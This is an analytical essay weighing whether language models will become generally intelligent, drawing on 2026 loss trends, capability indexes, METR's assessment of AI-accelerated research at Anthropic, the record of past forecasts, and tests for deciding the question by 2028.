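Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the correct tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. A loss of 0.91 therefore means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so over 100 tokens of code, the newer model gives the actual text about 3.3 million times as much probability as GPT-4 did.

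Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate.

Extra computing power is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With *b* at 0.05, that improvement would require 37 times the computing power even if *L*₀ were zero, and about 9,000 times if *L*₀ were 0.5. The true values for OpenAI's code may be different, but better data and training methods probably account for much of the improvement.

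In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests a less exciting explanation for the steep line. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with a lot of unused computing power available. If that is right, the line reflects a company catching up and should flatten again. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is shown to be better.

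Part of the contrast might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the first line look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, although OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

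How long the loss can keep falling depends partly on the supply of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with various combinations of each year's best public training recipe and best public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If data matters that much, progress could stall when good text runs out, unless text written by models can replace it. Patel and Han didn't test that, and they have no particular reason to expect a stall. They also suspect that very large models are less sensitive to the quality of their training data.

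The first premise looks sound for now. The loss is still falling, which is much stronger evidence about the next few years than the sevenfold speed-up.

### From lower error to wider ability

The second premise has some direct support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve.

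Those models had only been through pretraining, though, and later training breaks the link. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, Epoch AI's published scores on its own capability index rose by about 11 points in the 11 months between o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

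Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the progress happens without any fall in loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, the capability score for a given loss rises about 52% as fast as the score of the best such models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of their progress would have continued if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

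The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but two indexes of capability show no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR proposed as a hypothesis on 5 December: models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. A model could then become much better at predicting the next token without becoming equally better at using long written reasoning.

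None of this refutes the second premise, which allows for sources of ability other than lower loss. But it does make the loss curve a poor predictor of general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, a model at 0.76 is about five months from 0.70, but people could easily disagree about which capabilities count as "transformative".

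The premise also says that ability becomes *wider*. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress, so it matters how far its gains spread beyond tasks that a program can check. To test this, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model with 14 billion weights only on mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Reinforcement learning improved the model's results in other fields too, whereas training on worked solutions often made them worse. This is encouraging for the optimists, but many of the other tests, such as programming and science questions, also had definite answers.

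Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, kept rising at its old rate. In that test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that one possible explanation is that recent training hasn't concentrated on these conditions. If that is correct, abilities outside the target of training still improve, but not at the faster rate.

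In research from March 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects reviewed code that AI agents had written to fix real problems. All the code had passed automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half. An agent that scores 70% on the tests might therefore produce acceptable code for only about 35% of the problems.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. This suggests that progress isn't confined to clearly specified problems. But these are still programming tasks, and success on them is weak evidence that a model can advise a grieving family or run a school.

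### What might be missing

Sceptics often accept that the models will improve and deny that improvement of this kind leads to general intelligence. They think something is missing.

LeCun and Browning argued in 2022 that language carries only a small part of human knowledge, so training on language alone would never be enough, even if it lasted until the heat death of the universe. Read strictly, their argument doesn't apply to today's leading models, which learn from more than language, so those models' successes can't refute it.

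LeCun's broader view covers today's models, including those that learn from pictures. He thinks that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, giving a language model more pictures won't be enough. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models instead. Robots are a good way to test his view. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid, which counts somewhat against him, but a simulated room lacks real hazards such as wet floors and pets.

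Sutskever objects to how much practice the models need. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks the models are like the first student, but with even more practice.

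Rough arithmetic supports him. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Patel and Han mention training sets of hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is several hundred thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn from what they see and touch and have a head start from evolution, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

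It is less clear that the gap prevents general intelligence. A slow learner can learn to do almost everything if it has enough material. Slow learning is a problem for tasks with little material, such as a new job in a small firm where the only guidance is ten old files and a colleague about to retire. An optimist has to argue either that the models' wide training will let them learn such jobs quickly, as some now do with unfamiliar games, or that developers can make enough practice material for every job that matters.

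The lack of lasting learning is a more definite gap. Developers are trying to close it with saved notes and longer prompts, and they also retrain their models every few months. But retraining doesn't give a company's assistant what it would have learned by working there, unless someone trains a separate copy on that company's records.

Whether these gaps count against the third premise depends on what a "modest change" is. Reasoning mode is a useful precedent. In 2023 it was fair to say that language models couldn't work through a long problem and correct themselves. Developers then supplied much of that ability by changing the training, while the model still produced one token at a time. A sceptic can rightly reply that closing one gap is little evidence about the next, and too few gaps have closed so far to settle the matter by induction.

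### AI that speeds up AI research

If language models lack something that general intelligence requires, AI may help to find it. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The typical engineer at the company also merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. More code isn't the same as more progress, but in a METR note, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that an eightfold rise in code plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

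METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

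*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company had been hesitant about the figure, telling the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report in which the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

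Including models from other developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a reason in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, since they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case the same speed-up happened at two companies at different times, and the industry didn't speed up twice in a row.

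If the speedup is a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, Anthropic should remain at about twice its old pace, but if AI is driving the research, each better model should raise the pace again. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A toy calculation (not Cotra's own) shows how much depends on that "if". Suppose that an advance takes a year and doubles the speed of research. The next advance of the same size takes six months, the one after that takes three, and an unlimited number of advances would fit into two years. Now suppose that each advance is also twice as hard as the one before. Then every advance takes a year, and there is no explosion. A single doubling, which is roughly what METR measured, is consistent with both cases.

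### The record of predictions

In January 2022, LeCun said in an interview that a system trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly, although by then LeCun's example was on the internet. Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, since there is only one internet. OpenAI's loss figures for 2025 fit his prediction well, but those for 2026 did not.

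Optimists have also made wrong predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it was not. In 2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company itself, a very favourable setting for the prediction. Amodei was much more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing, which is common among people who build these systems.

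Extrapolating METR's time horizons has worked better. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, and later found a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2025. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. From there, the older trend predicts about four hours by February 2026, and the newer one about seven and a half. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. The confidence interval is wide, but even its lower bound of 5.3 hours is above the older trend.

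People also disagree about whether a forecast has held. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the speed-up METR found puts actual progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 110, and that the length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Both could be right, because models that can't do long, messy jobs alone may still speed up research if they do short ones fast enough.

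Forecasts for the coming decades differ even more. In a February 2026 note, METR's Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Both groups answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

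### What would count against each side

The prediction that language models will eventually be generally intelligent can't be proven wrong, because it has no deadline. A generally intelligent model would disprove the prediction that they never will be, but defenders of that prediction can always raise the standard for general intelligence. Both predictions become useful only with a date and a test that people agree on beforehand.

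The end of 2028 would be a reasonable date for several of them. If OpenAI's loss kept falling from 0.76 at the 2026 rate for two years, it would reach about 0.45, half that of GPT-4. By then it should be fairly obvious whether lower loss brings the abilities people are waiting for.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lower loss brings wider ability | The loss falls a long way by the end of 2028, but models still do badly at each new kind of task until developers train them for it |
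| Skill at checkable tasks carries over | Test scores keep rising, but maintainers still reject half of the code that passes |
| AI research is now feeding on itself | Anthropic's pace stays at about twice its old rate through 2027 |
| The models generalise too poorly | By the end of 2028, a model learns unfamiliar office jobs from about as many examples as a new employee needs |
| Predicting tokens can't teach a system about the physical world | By the end of 2028, a language model running a robot copes with strangers' kitchens about as well as a person does |

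Developers, or their models, might discover a new kind of system that learns from a few examples and remembers what it learns, and that might lead to general intelligence. People who expected AI to reach that point would have been right. LeCun would also have been right if the new system no longer worked by predicting tokens, a change that optimists could not fairly call modest.
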